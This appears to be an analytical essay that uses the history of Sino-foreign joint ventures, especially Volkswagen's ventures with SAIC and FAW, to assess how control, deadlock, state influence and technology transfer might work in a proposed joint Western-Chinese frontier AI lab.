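# Sino-foreign joint ventures as evidence for a joint frontier AI lab with Chinese partners

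## What a Sino-foreign joint venture is and how control is divided

A Sino-foreign joint venture is a company in China that foreign and Chinese firms own together, sharing its capital, board and profits. Western makers of cars, telephone exchanges, aircraft parts and chips have used this form for more than four decades, often with a state-linked partner, meaning a Chinese firm in which the central or a local government is the owner or a major shareholder. Some writers on AI policy now propose a joint AI lab, which Western and Chinese parties would own or run together to develop the most capable AI models. Industrial joint ventures are the longest record of private Western firms sharing companies with state-linked partners, so they are the nearest available evidence on how such a lab might work. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing who controlled the ventures.

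### Why foreign firms took a partner

A foreign firm could not lawfully set up alone in car assembly or other industries that the state restricted, because of ownership caps, which are legal limits on the share of a company that foreigners may hold. China's first joint venture statute, of 1979, set a minimum foreign share, normally 25% of the capital, but no maximum. However, The Christian Science Monitor's *China pens rules for ventures* (1980) reported that some officials might resist foreign stakes above half for ideological and political reasons, and that two early agreements, for a hotel in Peking and a woollen-goods factory in Xinjiang, required the Chinese side to put in 51%. China set a written cap of 50% for the car industry in 1994. According to Chambers' *Joint Ventures 2024* (2024), a guide for lawyers, the government removed the limit on foreign shares in car making with a list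 of restricted sectors that took effect on 1 January 2022.

The cap was based on a policy known as technology for market access, under which foreign firms could sell in China if they shared know-how, usually through a joint venture. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, by the economists Bai, Barwick and colleagues, traces the policy to a visit by General Motors in October 1978. The company's chief executive, Thomas Murphy, suggested a joint venture to his hosts, who did not know the concept. Officials passed the idea to Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, who backed it. General Motors' board then vetoed the investment, and the company did not enter China until 1997.

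The early ventures transferred little technology. Before 1994, China charged a tariff of 180% or 220% on imported finished passenger cars, depending on engine size, and a lower tariff on parts. A foreign carmaker could therefore ship an outdated model as a kit, have the venture assemble it, and profit from selling the kit. The rules of the 1980s did not require it to teach anyone how to design a car. The State Council, China's central government, responded in 1994 with an industrial policy that included the 50% cap, prohibited the assembly of such kits, rewarded the use of local parts, and required each venture to set up a research centre for product development.

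Bai and colleagues interpret the 50% limit on foreign ownership as a compromise. A larger foreign share would have weakened the Chinese partner's say over product development and purchasing, the areas where it was meant to learn. A smaller share, combined with a requirement to transfer technology, might have deterred foreign investors or led them to bring only old models. In the first four car ventures, all formed before the policy, the foreign partners held 31%, 50%, 40% and 30%. After the policy, foreign partners almost always took the full 50%.

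Foreign firms also had reasons to want a local partner. Nationalisation was still a threat in 1978, and the economic theory that Bai and colleagues draw on treats shared ownership as partial insurance, because a government that seizes or overtaxes the business then also hurts a domestic owner. A local partner also brought land, distribution and money. *China* (Xu, Wang and Li, 2025), a guide to joint ventures from the law firm Han Kun, still lists these advantages among foreign investors' motives.

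The written requirements on technology have since loosened. According to China Law & Practice's *Implementing Regulations for the PRC Sino-foreign Equity Joint Venture Law* (2001), a July 2001 revision stopped making technology exchange and increased exports conditions for founding a venture. The National People's Congress' *Foreign Investment Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) then barred government departments and their staff from forcing technology transfer by administrative means, but the ban does not obviously cover a partner who asks for technical drawings as a condition of signing.

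### The legal form and its reform

For forty years most of these companies were equity joint ventures, a form with its own statute. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Chinese-Foreign Equity Joint Ventures* (1990), an amended version of the 1979 text, the partners shared profits and losses in proportion to their capital. The government had to approve their contract and their articles of association, the registered document that sets out a company's governing bodies, votes and powers. Any technology the foreign partner contributed had to be "really advanced", and a foreign partner that deliberately passed off outdated equipment owed compensation.

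The board of directors was the highest authority in a joint venture, with no shareholders' meeting above it. Each partner appointed and replaced its own directors, and if one side took the chair, the other took the vice-chair. The board decided the budget, the development plans, the distribution of profits and the choice of general manager. The State Council's *Regulations on the Implementation of the Law of the People's Republic* (2001) allocated seats in proportion to capital and set a quorum of more than two thirds of the directors. They also required unanimity among the directors present to change the articles of association, change the registered capital, merge or divide the company, or end it. All other decisions followed the voting rules the partners had written into the articles.

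The Foreign Investment Law, in force since 1 January 2020, repealed this separate regime and placed joint ventures under the ordinary Company Law. The main differences for control are these:

| | Equity joint venture rules | Company Law |
|---|---|---|
| Highest organ | Board of directors | Shareholders' meeting |
| Choice of directors | Each partner appoints its own | Shareholders elect them |
| Changes to articles or capital, mergers, dissolution | Every director present must agree | Two thirds of shareholders' votes |
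| Legal representative | Chair of the board | A director or manager, as the articles provide |

The third row matters most to a small shareholder. A foreign firm with 30% of the capital could stop a merger under the old rules with the vote of a single director at the board meeting, but a Chinese partner with 70% can now approve one alone. A foreign firm with 40% or 50% can still block a merger, because the other side cannot reach two thirds. Global Law Experts' *Corporate Governance of Sino-Foreign Joint Ventures*, an article for foreign investors, advises minority partners to bargain for a higher threshold and warns that the Chinese side may refuse. Faegre Drinker's *Comparison of Joint Venture Law and Foreign Investment Law* describes a change in how directors take office that also makes negotiated terms more important, because a partner that once appointed its own directors now needs an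 agreement that the other partner will vote for them.

Existing ventures had until the end of 2024, five years in all, to adapt. Under the State Council's *Regulation on the Implementation of the Foreign Investment Law* (2019), the registration authority stops handling other filings for a venture that has not adapted, and publicizes its noncompliance. The regulation let partners keep their original contract terms on share transfers, profits and leftover assets. Even so, Global Law Experts report that many ventures missed the deadline because the partners could not agree on new articles. These ventures may be unable to record a new person with authority to bind the company, because that person's name is a registered item.

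### Five levers of control

A partner in a joint venture has five possible sources of control, and press releases give only the first, the size of its stake. Equity determines votes at the shareholders' meeting and shares of profit. The second source is the board, where seats and voting rules determine which proposals pass. The third is the power to appoint the managers who run the company between meetings. The fourth is ownership of the technology and brands on which the venture depends. The fifth is the authority to sign. The legal representative is the only person registered to bind the company, and the company seal, or chop, is the registered stamp that makes its documents valid.

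Partners usually agree that certain decisions, which lawyers call reserved matters, need unanimity or a supermajority, so that either partner can block them. The four in the 2001 regulations were a statutory minimum, and contracts often add others, such as the sale of major assets. Each addition protects the weaker partner but also adds another decision that can end in deadlock, where neither partner can carry the decision and no agreed procedure breaks the tie.

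Suppose a foreign carmaker and a Chinese state-owned group each hold 50% of a venture and each fill five of its ten board seats. The foreign directors propose a budget that pays for a new model, but the Chinese directors want a second plant for the old model. The statute never required unanimity on a budget, so the articles of association set the majority it needs. The board splits five to five, which is not a majority, so the budget fails. The Chinese directors' proposal fails in the same way.

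If the articles of association refer a budget dispute to the shareholders, partners who each own 50% can deadlock again. An extra percentage point would give one partner control of the decision only if a simple majority is enough. If the partners have made the budget a reserved matter, even an 80% owner cannot approve it without the other partner's consent.

If the articles give the chair of the board a casting vote, the chair's side wins this vote and every other that needs a simple majority. Under the old regulations, the other side's five directors could prevent the meeting by staying away and sending no proxies, because the quorum was more than two thirds of the board, which meant seven directors out of ten.

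Production continues while the board is deadlocked, because the general manager can still order parts, pay wages and set schedules under powers the board has already delegated. Dismissing the general manager takes a board resolution, and that vote would also split five to five. The longer a stalemate lasts, the more it favours the partner whose people already hold the management posts. The 1979 statute reduced this advantage by dividing the posts of general manager and deputy between the two sides. The 2001 regulations required the general manager to consult the deputies on important issues but did not give the deputies a veto.

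If the foreign carmaker owns the design of the new model, it can refuse to license it, and the Chinese directors cannot outvote that refusal. It can also refuse to supply a successor to the old model, which makes the second plant a poor investment. How much control this gives the carmaker depends on how the technology entered the venture. A firm that contributes a patent as capital must transfer it to the venture, whereas a licensor remains the owner. Xu and colleagues note that licensing has become the more popular option because it offers flexibility and control. However, the 2001 regulations normally limited licences to ten years, gave the venture the right to keep using the technology after expiry, and required the parties to share improvements on reciprocal terms.

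Control also depends on who can sign for the venture. If the legal representative comes from the Chinese side, he might order machinery for the second plant without an approved budget. Under the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the venture bears the consequences of what its legal representative does in its name, and limits in the articles do not count against an outsider who acted in good faith. The venture would therefore owe the supplier the money. It could then claim compensation from the representative if he was at fault, but somebody would have to bring that claim on its behalf. Replacing him requires a valid resolution, and a resolution is invalid if too few people attended or voted for it, so the five foreign directors cannot replace him by meeting on their own. If the partners agree on a successor, the new representative signs the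 application to change the register, so the old one cannot block it by withholding his signature. Control of the company seal, however, lies with whoever physically holds it.

Under the old statute, disputes that the board could not settle went to mediation or arbitration, in China or before another body the partners had agreed on. Arbitrators can decide whether a partner broke the contract, but a disagreement over which car to build may not involve a breach. The partners must then follow a procedure they put in writing beforehand, such as an option for one to buy out the other, or dissolve the company.

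Bai and colleagues write that equal partnership gave Chinese carmakers firm control over key decisions. That is too strong if it rests on votes alone, because half the seats let a partner block a decision but not make one by itself. Which side directed a 50/50 venture depended on who managed it, who controlled its technology and who could sign for it, and the ownership cap didn't determine any of these.

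### When the partner belongs to the state

The example so far leaves out a difference between private and state-linked partners. Both can vote, withhold their assets or sue, but a state-linked partner's owner also has powers over the venture that are not in the articles of association.

The state's most obvious source of influence over a joint venture is regulation. Under the 2001 regulations, government authorities approved the founding contract, every amendment to the articles, any transfer of shares to an outsider and each technology agreement. When the Chinese partner was a state firm, the state was therefore both a party to the venture and its approver. Unless the Chinese partner contributed the site as part of its capital, the venture also paid the government to use it. Financial institutions could be shareholders too. Volkswagen held half of its first Chinese venture, founded in 1984,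 and the other half belonged to a Shanghai tractor company, a national automotive corporation and, with 15%, a trust company of the Bank of China. In telecoms, rail and power, the main customers are also state bodies. The Foreign Investment Law promises foreign-funded firms fair competition in government procurement, and its implementing regulation forbids buyers to discriminate by ownership, but a supplier that depends on a few public buyers has reason to be careful about enforcing these rules.

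These roles change the bargaining over the tied budget because the foreign partner may soon need a permit, a loan or an order from another arm of the Chinese partner's owner. That need can affect the negotiation even if nobody makes a threat.

State ownership also slows and shapes the partner's own decisions. Global Law Experts describe a rule that requires major decisions, senior appointments, large projects and large sums to go through a formal internal procedure, including prior review by the firm's Communist Party committee. The Chinese directors may therefore come to board meetings with a position they have no authority to change. State firms must also preserve and increase the value of public assets, and the same article warns that this can make them resist research spending that lowers short-term results. Rules written for a parent group tend to apply to its lower subsidiaries too,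 so choosing a small local partner may not avoid them.

The Chinese partner and the state can have different goals, though. Bai and colleagues found that in the car industry of the early 1990s, the central government wanted a domestic industry able to compete abroad, while the managers of state-owned carmakers pursued production and sales targets. A manager who could meet those targets by assembling a foreign model had little reason to pay for developing a Chinese one. By requiring research centres, the 1994 policy put pressure on these managers as well as on the foreign firms.

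## Volkswagen with SAIC and FAW, 1984 to 2026

Volkswagen has built cars in China for more than thirty years through joint ventures with two state-owned groups, Shanghai's SAIC and First Automobile Works (FAW) in the north-eastern city of Changchun. It has never owned more than half of either venture, but for most of that time it decided which models the factories built because it owned the designs. Chinese officials decided how many cars the factories could assemble and influenced who bought them.

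### The Shanghai contract

In 1978, China's Ministry of Machine Building invited several foreign carmakers to discuss a joint venture. Messmann (2017), in *A German Lawyer in the Far East*, recalls that Toyota, General Motors and Renault soon lost interest because they expected China to take their know-how and then sell its own cars, even abroad. Messmann was a lawyer for Volkswagen and later deputy general manager of the Shanghai venture, so he tells the story from the foreign side. Volkswagen judged the risk differently, but needed five years of talks to get a contract. The Chinese negotiators had to report constantly to their superiors, and Chen Yun, one of the country's most powerful leaders, deliberately held up approval.

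The partners signed a 25-year agreement in the autumn of 1984. Volkswagen owned half of the venture, and three Chinese shareholders with different roles owned the rest. Shanghai Tractor and Automobile Corporation, which later became SAIC, was the industrial partner and held 25%. The Bank of China held 15% and joined to guarantee the payment of Volkswagen's dividends. The China National Automotive Industry Corporation held 10% and had joined the talks mainly to supervise them for the state.

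Volkswagen appointed five of the ten directors, including the first vice-chair. The Shanghai company appointed three, including the chair, and the other two Chinese shareholders appointed one each. The board decided matters including the product programme, the investment plan and the budget. The contract required unanimity on many of them, well beyond the legal minimum.

Four executives ran the joint venture from day to day. The Shanghai company chose the managing director and the head of personnel. Volkswagen chose the technical director and the deputy managing director, who was responsible for finance, purchasing and sales.

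The contract ran to about 500 pages. Its appendices included a technology transfer agreement, pricing rules and a programme for raising the share of local parts. In Messmann's experience, though, Chinese partners treated a signed contract as a record that the parties could amend whenever circumstances changed, and took offence if the other side insisted on the text.

Martin Posth, the venture's first German vice-chairman according to Xinhua's *VW* (2008), described its early years in his memoir, *1,000 Days in Shanghai*. According to the South China Morning Post's review, *VW conquers long and winding road*, he arrived to find derelict factory grounds and then had to satisfy both China's central planners and Volkswagen's headquarters in Wolfsburg. Midway through the book, he realises that nobody in the firm knows whether their colleagues want the same thing, and the managers write a mission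 statement.

An excerpt in China Economic Review's *A Santana story* shows that a formal post gave managers little guarantee of control over the factory floor. The German managers found that the paint shop was adding mercury to its paint, and they called in an expert to deal with it. Over the weekend someone emptied the mercury into the river, and Posth never learned who had done it.

### A 40% stake in Changchun

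Volkswagen began talks with FAW in 1988 and signed a contract two years later. Messmann attributes the speed to more experienced Chinese negotiators and the central government's evident wish for the project. Most of the first car plant came from a factory that Volkswagen had closed at Westmoreland in the United States. Volkswagen Group China's *Partner* dates the founding of the venture, FAW-Volkswagen, to February 1991.

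FAW took 60% of the capital and Volkswagen 40%, but Messmann writes that the venture had the same structure as the one in Shanghai. If the board seats followed the capital, FAW's directors could outvote Volkswagen's on any matter that did not require a unanimous vote. FAW's larger stake also gave it a larger share of the profits.

Majority ownership also mattered for accounting. In 2011, FAW planned to transfer 9% of the venture to Audi, Volkswagen's luxury subsidiary, which would have left the Chinese side with 51%. *Volkswagen Demands More Of Its Second Chinese Wife* (Schmitt, 2011) explains that FAW wanted to keep a majority so that it could report all of the venture's revenue as its own. The venture's board had reportedly approved the plan, but Messmann still gives the split as 60 to 40 in 2017.

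In 1997, FAW and the venture set up a separate company to sell the cars, and each took half. Volkswagen owned 40% of the venture, so its indirect interest in the sales company was only 20%. FAW had the other 80%, with 50% held directly and 30% through the venture.

### Raising the Santana's local content

The Shanghai venture started by assembling the Santana, a saloon car, from complete kits that Volkswagen shipped from abroad. *The Limits of Liberalization* (Oh, 2012), a dissertation on Chinese local governments and the car industry, reports that in early 1987 local suppliers provided only tyres, radios and aerials, which made up 2.7% of the car's value. Volkswagen had little reason to buy more parts locally, because its established suppliers produced in large volumes and were cheaper, and it did not want to put its name on weak parts.

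Volkswagen also earned money from the kits it sold to the venture. If it had charged 100 marks more for each kit, the venture's profit would have fallen by 100 marks per kit, but Volkswagen would have borne only half of that loss while keeping the whole price increase. The same incentive later applied to SAIC, whose subsidiaries made parts for the Santana. Oh lists these parts sales among SAIC's main sources of revenue, along with its share of the venture's profits and the margin between the factory price and the distribution price. Each partner gained when the venture bought from its own side, so the dispute over local content was partly about who would earn the supplier's profit, and a board with five directors from each side was poorly suited to settling it.

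The central government intervened instead. Zhu Rongji, then vice-chair of the State Economic Commission and soon to be mayor of Shanghai, spoke to a conference on the Santana on 24 December 1987. In the speech, published as *Indigenizing Production of the Santana* (Zhu 2017), he put local content at 12.6%, compared with 17.8% for jeeps built by another joint venture in Beijing. Even the 12.6% overstated progress, because only parts worth 6% had replaced imports.

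Each kit cost $9,500 in foreign currency, which China lacked, and the finished car sold for $16,900. Zhu thought the Santana could not compete at this price and sold only because the government had halted imports of all other saloons. He told the conference not to rely on the Germans, because with kits "they will still make money".

Zhu then set out two restrictions. Shanghai could buy the 89,000 kits already under contract, at $9,500 each or about $850 million in total, but no more. Annual output could rise only in step with the local share of parts. He wanted that share to reach 30% in 1988, 50% in 1989 and 85% in 1990, and he warned that the factory might otherwise have to shut. The state controlled both the foreign currency and the permission to import, so it could impose these restrictions without a board vote or Volkswagen's consent.

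Pressure alone worked poorly in other cities. Oh describes how officials in Beijing and Guangzhou pushed American Motors and Peugeot to use more local parts but did little to develop the firms that would make them. Both ventures had years of friction, and Peugeot left in 1997, selling its factories to Honda.

Shanghai paid to build a supply industry. In 1987, the city created a leading group for the car industry under the mayor, with a localisation office that had full-time staff. When a factory wanted to make a part, the office assessed which technology the factory had to license and which equipment it had to import, then arranged a loan. The money came from a surcharge of 28,000 yuan on every Santana, about 16% of its price, which raised more than 5 billion yuan between 1988 and 1994.

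Santana buyers therefore financed the suppliers, and the city made sure there were enough buyers. It required the taxi companies it owned to buy only Santanas. In the 1990s, it charged 10,000 yuan to license one of Volkswagen's models and 80,000 to 100,000 yuan for other makes.

Volkswagen cooperated under this pressure, partly because its sales in Europe were falling and it wanted to succeed in China. It set up a special group in Wolfsburg, gave parts makers technical documents and introduced its German suppliers to Chinese firms, but it did not invest in parts production itself. Local content reached 92.9% in 1997. *German and Japanese Auto JVs in China* (Thun, 2004) counts 2 active suppliers in 1986 and 248 in 1997.

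Zhu had asked for a national supply industry, with bids from the whole country, and Jiang Zemin, then mayor of Shanghai, had said he wanted a "China" brand rather than a "Shanghai" one. In 1997, however, about 85% of the venture's purchases came from within the city, according to Thun's figures. This suited the city and SAIC, but it may have stopped the venture from choosing better or cheaper suppliers elsewhere.

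Thun argues that a foreign carmaker's success in China depended heavily on its ability to neutralise its Chinese partner's influence. He contrasts Volkswagen's "developmental" partner in Shanghai with Honda's "silent" partner in Guangzhou. The Shanghai venture's market share fell from 54% in 1996 to 15.5% in the first eight months of 2004, which is consistent with his argument. But the venture had won its earlier share in a heavily protected market, and would probably have lost much of that share to new competitors with any partner.

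### Who controlled what

The localisation programme moved the production of parts to China but left the design of the car abroad. Oh finds that Volkswagen kept control of strategic decisions on new models, technology transfer, sales and pricing. Volkswagen did most of the development work for the Santana's successor, the Santana 2000, in Brazil. Chinese engineers worked on its exterior styling and adaptation from 1992 to 1995. They learned to modify a car, which takes much less knowledge than developing one. Studies of many ventures measure how far such knowledge spread to other Chinese firms.

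SAIC held the distribution rights, so Volkswagen's say over pricing presumably stopped at the factory gate.

SAIC's other advantage was its closeness to the city government. Thun's chart of Shanghai's car administration in 1997 places SAIC and the localisation office under the same director. Oh says the office's first head was Lu Jian, a vice-chairman of the city's economic commission. A 1991 photograph in Zhu's book shows Lu Ji'an, apparently the same man, as chair of Shanghai Volkswagen. If so, a German director who opposed the chair in a board meeting was opposing someone with influence over the loans that the venture's suppliers depended on.

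The division of management posts has lasted. In 2008, Volkswagen appointed a new deputy managing director at the Shanghai venture, who also ran the commercial side (Ally, *VW changes management at Shanghai venture*, 2008). When Audi signed a cooperation agreement with SAIC, the venture's president, Jia Jianxu, was also a vice president of SAIC, and its first vice president, Holger Santel, headed commercial affairs. By December 2024, Tao Hailong had become general manager, and Santel was still the first deputy (China Daily, *SAIC Volkswagen plots course for next decade*, 2024).

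The Changchun venture has also had a Chinese president, Zhang Pijie, who held the post when production of a new Golf began, according to Volkswagen Group China. Volkswagen has supervised its stakes since 2004 through its own holding company in Beijing, which also handles purchasing, personnel and relations with the government. The holding company gave Volkswagen a stronger organisation in China but did not change its share of the votes in either venture.

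Managers contested many decisions that never went to a board vote. *Control Dynamics in a Chinese-German Joint Venture* (Dai, 2010) examines FAW-Volkswagen over 17 years and identifies conflicts over local parts, cost and quality, and staff rotation. Both partners used technical arguments to gain control. An FAW employee told Dai that Volkswagen's people followed procedures step by step, whereas FAW's people were flexible but tended to take shortcuts. Quality standards were a cultural preference for Volkswagen, but they also gave it an advantage, because it knew the specifications best and could often win arguments about whether a local part was good enough.

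### Partners with other partners

Neither side relied only on the other. According to the review of Posth's memoir in China Economic Review, officials sought concessions by hinting that they might go to a competitor. SAIC went to one in 1997, when it founded a second joint venture, with General Motors. Oh argues that SAIC needed another foreign partner to counterbalance Volkswagen's bargaining power.

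General Motors also agreed to a separate $50 million engineering centre, which it owned equally with SAIC. Volkswagen had been unwilling to invest in research in China during more than a decade with SAIC, but later opened a design centre in Shanghai. SAIC seems to have achieved more by threatening to learn from another company than through its directors' votes.

SAIC, Volkswagen's partner in Shanghai, also invested in Chery, a Chinese carmaker that produced what China Economic Review considers a copy of the Volkswagen Jetta. Volkswagen made the Jetta with FAW. Volkswagen could not use its half of the seats on the Shanghai venture's board to block SAIC's investment in Chery, because a director's veto covers only what the venture does. To restrain a partner's other investments, a foreign firm needs a separate promise not to compete and a way to enforce it.

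Volkswagen has since put its partners in competition with each other, whether or not it meant to. FAW-Volkswagen added Audi to its product line in 1995 and still builds many of Audi's models for China. Audi now also makes cars with SAIC, under a separate brand. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita observes that these parallel ranges give Volkswagen flexibility but may take sales from one another. If they do, FAW earns nothing from the sales that go to the cars made with SAIC.

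### The Urumqi plant

Volkswagen's greatest reputational risk came from a small plant in Urumqi, in Xinjiang, a region where Western governments accuse China of human rights violations. A subsidiary of the Shanghai venture opened the plant in 2013 with capacity for 50,000 cars a year. By 2024 it had stopped making cars and employed about 170 people to inspect them. Volkswagen said an audit it commissioned had found no evidence of forced labour, but the criticism continued.

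In November 2024 the venture sold the plant. AP's *Volkswagen and Chinese partner SAIC to sell joint venture plant* reported that the buyer was the Shanghai Motor Vehicle Inspection Center and that the staff would keep their jobs. The venture also sold test tracks at Turpan, in Xinjiang, and at Anting, near Shanghai. Volkswagen Group cited "economic reasons" for selling the plant and did not mention human rights.

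The economic explanation is plausible because the car plant no longer made cars, but it was also an explanation SAIC could accept in public. Critics in Europe and America held Volkswagen responsible for the site, although it owned only half of the venture and could not sell or close the site alone. The two companies announced the sale and the extension of their contract on the same day. Volkswagen may have traded one for the other, though neither company has said so.

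### Falling profits and technology from China

Volkswagen made a great deal of money from the ventures while they sold German designs. Volkswagen Group reported that its share of their operating profit was €5.2 billion in 2014, up €0.9 billion from 2013. Because Volkswagen did not control the ventures, it left their sales out of the group's revenue and included only its share of their profits in its financial result.

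Rzeczpospolita reports profits of €958 million for 2025, less than a fifth of the 2014 result. It cites the German newspaper Handelsblatt for profits of €4 billion to €5 billion in the best years. Volkswagen had lost its place as China's best-selling car brand to BYD, a Chinese maker of electric cars, and in 2025 it fell to third, behind Geely. Its ventures with SAIC and FAW together regained the lead in the first two months of 2026, with 13.9% of the market, but two months is too short to show a recovery.

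Chinese buyers had turned to electric cars with advanced software, and Volkswagen went to Chinese firms for the technology. In 2023, it paid $700 million for 4.99% of XPeng, a Chinese electric carmaker, and the two companies set up joint development centres. From 2026, Volkswagen's new electric cars in China were to use an electronic architecture developed through this partnership. One of them, the ID. UNYX 08, took 24 months to develop and uses XPeng's automated driving systems.

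Volkswagen's 4.99% stake in XPeng is too small to win a shareholder vote on its own, so its access to the software presumably depends on its contracts with XPeng. The deal also bypassed SAIC and FAW. Volkswagen has further reduced its dependence on them by raising its stake in a third venture, Volkswagen Anhui, to 75%.

Audi's cooperation with SAIC reverses the roles of 1984 more completely. In 2024 they launched a brand only for China, written AUDI in capitals and without Audi's four rings. Its first car, the E5 Sportback, went on sale in 2025. According to Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper citing other media reports, the partners developed it in 18 months with batteries, electric powertrains, infotainment software and driver-assistance systems from SAIC. Volkswagen had once provided the design and asked its partner for suppliers and customers, but SAIC provided much of the E5,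 and Audi's name was a large part of the foreign side's contribution.

In September 2026, Audi and SAIC founded a development centre in Shanghai with a staff of about 300. They plan four more models there, the first for 2028. The centre is a joint venture, but Reuters' *Audi and SAIC set up innovation hub for China-exclusive brand* notes that the companies have not disclosed how they divide its ownership. SAIC says the centre will combine Audi's engineering with its own experience of developing cars in China. Global Times reports that the centre will work on entire vehicles, including vehicle dynamics, where SAIC may still have something to learn.

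On 26 November 2024, SAIC and Volkswagen signed an extension of the older venture, in Shanghai, to 2040. The previous contract would have run until 2030. *Shanghai-based SAIC Volkswagen extends partnership to 2040* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce, 2024) describes this as the second renewal and gives the partnership's total length as 55 years. Volkswagen said it signed early because new models take time to plan and finance. The venture intends to launch 18 new models by 2030, including 15 developed exclusively for China.

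After the renewal, Volkswagen still owns half of the joint venture, but the venture's most important technology no longer comes only from Germany. In the 1980s, Volkswagen could have left the factory without a new car by refusing to license the next model. The same refusal would hurt SAIC less now, because SAIC can build its own electric cars and sell them abroad. Volkswagen's equity and posts have changed little, but they protect it less than they did when only Volkswagen could supply the car.

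FAW-Volkswagen still imports German products as well as building them. Gasgoo's *FAW-Volkswagen and Volkswagen Group sign cooperation MOU* (2026) reports that the venture has agreed to import Audi cars and selected parts from 2027. It is also expanding its sales of Chinese-built cars abroad, which will bring it into markets where Volkswagen already sells cars without a partner.

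## How much technology passed to Chinese firms: studies of many joint ventures

The history of one company cannot establish how much of its technology came from a joint venture. SAIC spent decades building cars with Volkswagen and now develops its own electric cars, but we cannot observe what it would have learned without Volkswagen. It might have learned much of what it knows in other ways, by hiring engineers from foreign firms, sharing their suppliers or taking apart their cars. Bai and colleagues classify BYD and Geely, the two Chinese companies that have overtaken Volkswagen in China, as having no foreign joint venture partner. Well-known cases also tend to be unusual, since people write about the ventures that did very well or very badly.

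Economists deal with this problem by comparing Chinese firms that had foreign partners with firms that did not. They can then estimate how much difference a partner made, though they learn little about how disputes in the boardroom were settled.

### Chinese carmakers with and without a foreign partner

The most detailed comparison is Bai and colleagues' study of the car industry, published in the American Economic Review in 2025. The study used surveys of recent car buyers by J.D. Power, a market research firm, which covered nearly every passenger car model made in China between 2001 and 2014. One survey counted the faults owners found in their first 90 days, in nine areas such as the engine and the seats. The other asked how satisfied they were with ten aspects of the car, including fuel economy. In 2014, J.D. Power questioned 18,884 owners, about 110 for each model.

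Bai and colleagues sorted the cars into three groups. The first group came from the joint ventures. The second, the "affiliated" models, were cars that the Chinese partners developed and sold under their own brands, outside the venture. The third, the "non-affiliated" models, came from Chinese firms without a foreign partner.

| Faults per 100 cars | 2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture models | 278 | 95 |
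| Affiliated Chinese models | 508 | 123 |
| Non-affiliated Chinese models | 349 | 133 |

The affiliated firms started last and finished ahead of the other Chinese firms, but this is only weak evidence that the partnerships worked. Each of the two Chinese averages for 2003 covers only four models. All the affiliated firms were state-owned, and firms that start with very poor cars have the most room to improve. Bai and colleagues also could not compare a partner's cars before and after its venture began, because the partners had no cars of their own before then.

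They therefore tested whether each Chinese partner became good at the same things as its joint venture. BMW's venture with the Chinese carmaker Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW does better on interiors. If the Chinese partners learned from these ventures, Brilliance's own cars should have better engines than their overall quality would predict, and FAW's own cars should have better interiors than theirs would predict.

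Bai and colleagues first adjusted for each model's overall quality in each year and for what was typical of its vehicle class at the time. This left a profile of the car's relative strengths and weaknesses. They then paired Chinese models with joint venture models on sale in the same year, which gave 13,946 pairs, and tested whether the profiles were more alike in the 723 pairs where the Chinese firm was a partner in the venture than in the rest.

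Chinese partners' own cars were slightly better on the dimensions where their joint ventures' cars were better. When a joint venture's car was one standard deviation (a common unit of spread) better on some dimension, the partner's own car in the same class was 0.098 standard deviations better on it than other Chinese firms' cars. The figure was 0.584 for two cars of the same class from a single joint venture, so the partner's cars resembled the joint venture's about 17% as much as the joint venture's cars resembled each other.

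The resemblance was clear only where the joint venture was more than ten years old, and Bai and colleagues found none for ventures formed after 2000. This pattern helps to rule out the possibility that companies had chosen partners with similar strengths, because the older ventures date from a time when Chinese firms made almost no passenger cars. Chance also played a part in the choice of partners. The Chinese minister whose visit led to the Shanghai venture had gone to Germany to see Daimler-Benz, and went to Volkswagen because he noticed how many of its cars were on the road.

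Other explanations were no better supported. The resemblance persisted when the partner's factory was in a different province from the venture's. It was no stronger where car buyers knew about the partnership, although 74% of those surveyed could link BMW with Brilliance and only 7% could link Peugeot's parent company with its partner Changan. Patent transfers and licences cannot account for it either, because only 27 of the industry's 10,626 came from a joint venture.

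The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because only about a dozen Chinese carmakers had foreign partners. When Bai and colleagues assigned partners to firms at random, 8% of the assignments produced an effect as large as the real one. They note that this test is very demanding, because with so few firms a random assignment often reproduces some of the real partnerships.

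### What the 8.3% measures

Bai and colleagues conclude that ownership ties account for 8.3% of the improvement in affiliated models between 2001 and 2014. Affiliated models had 498 faults per 100 cars in 2001, 319 more than the joint venture models' average of 179 over the whole period. Multiplying that gap by 0.098 gives about 31 faults, which is 8.3% of the total drop of 375 faults per 100 cars in affiliated models.

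The study measures the benefit to partner firms "relative to nonaffiliated domestic models," according to its abstract. If BMW's presence in China had taught its partner Brilliance and the unaffiliated BYD equally well how to build a better engine, the study would have found no effect, because Brilliance would have gained nothing that BYD lacked. The 8.3% is the extra benefit of being the partner, on top of whatever every Chinese carmaker gained from having foreign firms in the country. The remaining 91.7% combines that general learning with the firms' own efforts, and the study does not separate them.

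The figure also depends on an assumption. Bai and colleagues measured how *relative* strengths passed between firms and assumed that overall quality passed at the same rate. The 2022 revision of an earlier version, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2020), used a different calculation and arrived at 3.8% to 12.7% for 2007 to 2014, so a modest effect is a safer conclusion than any exact percentage.

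The study does not measure some of what foreign firms feared losing. Fault counts do not capture cheaper production, except where it also led to better cars. Nor do they measure the ability to design a new car, which a company can lack even if it builds reliable ones. Bai and colleagues did not estimate the cost to foreign firms. They also treated the foreign models sold in China as fixed, although Volkswagen or Toyota might have brought newer technology if they could have owned their factories outright.

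Duarte, who summarised the study for Harvard, therefore goes too far in presenting it as a counterpoint to stories of coerced technology loss. Foreign firms could have lost a lot of technology to Chinese firms overall, even if their partners gained only slightly more than other Chinese firms did.

### Workers and suppliers

Bai and colleagues studied how knowledge reached the Chinese partners. They collected the career histories of 52,898 people from the Chinese version of LinkedIn and found 617 who had moved from a joint venture to a Chinese carmaker. About 27% of them went to the venture's own Chinese partner, compared with the 9% expected by chance. Cars resembled each other more where more people had moved, and the extra movement between partners could explain 34% of the resemblance.

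Shared suppliers could explain another 14%. An affiliated model shared an average of 12 suppliers with the joint venture's model, compared with 5.4 for an unrelated pair. A supplier that makes transmission parts to a foreign carmaker's standard can sell parts of similar quality to a Chinese carmaker.

These shares are rough. The 2022 version of the paper put them at up to 54% for workers and 65% for suppliers, and the LinkedIn data cover only some of the people who changed jobs. Firms might also hire from the venture because they already plan to build similar cars, so the figures do not prove that the new staff caused the improvement.

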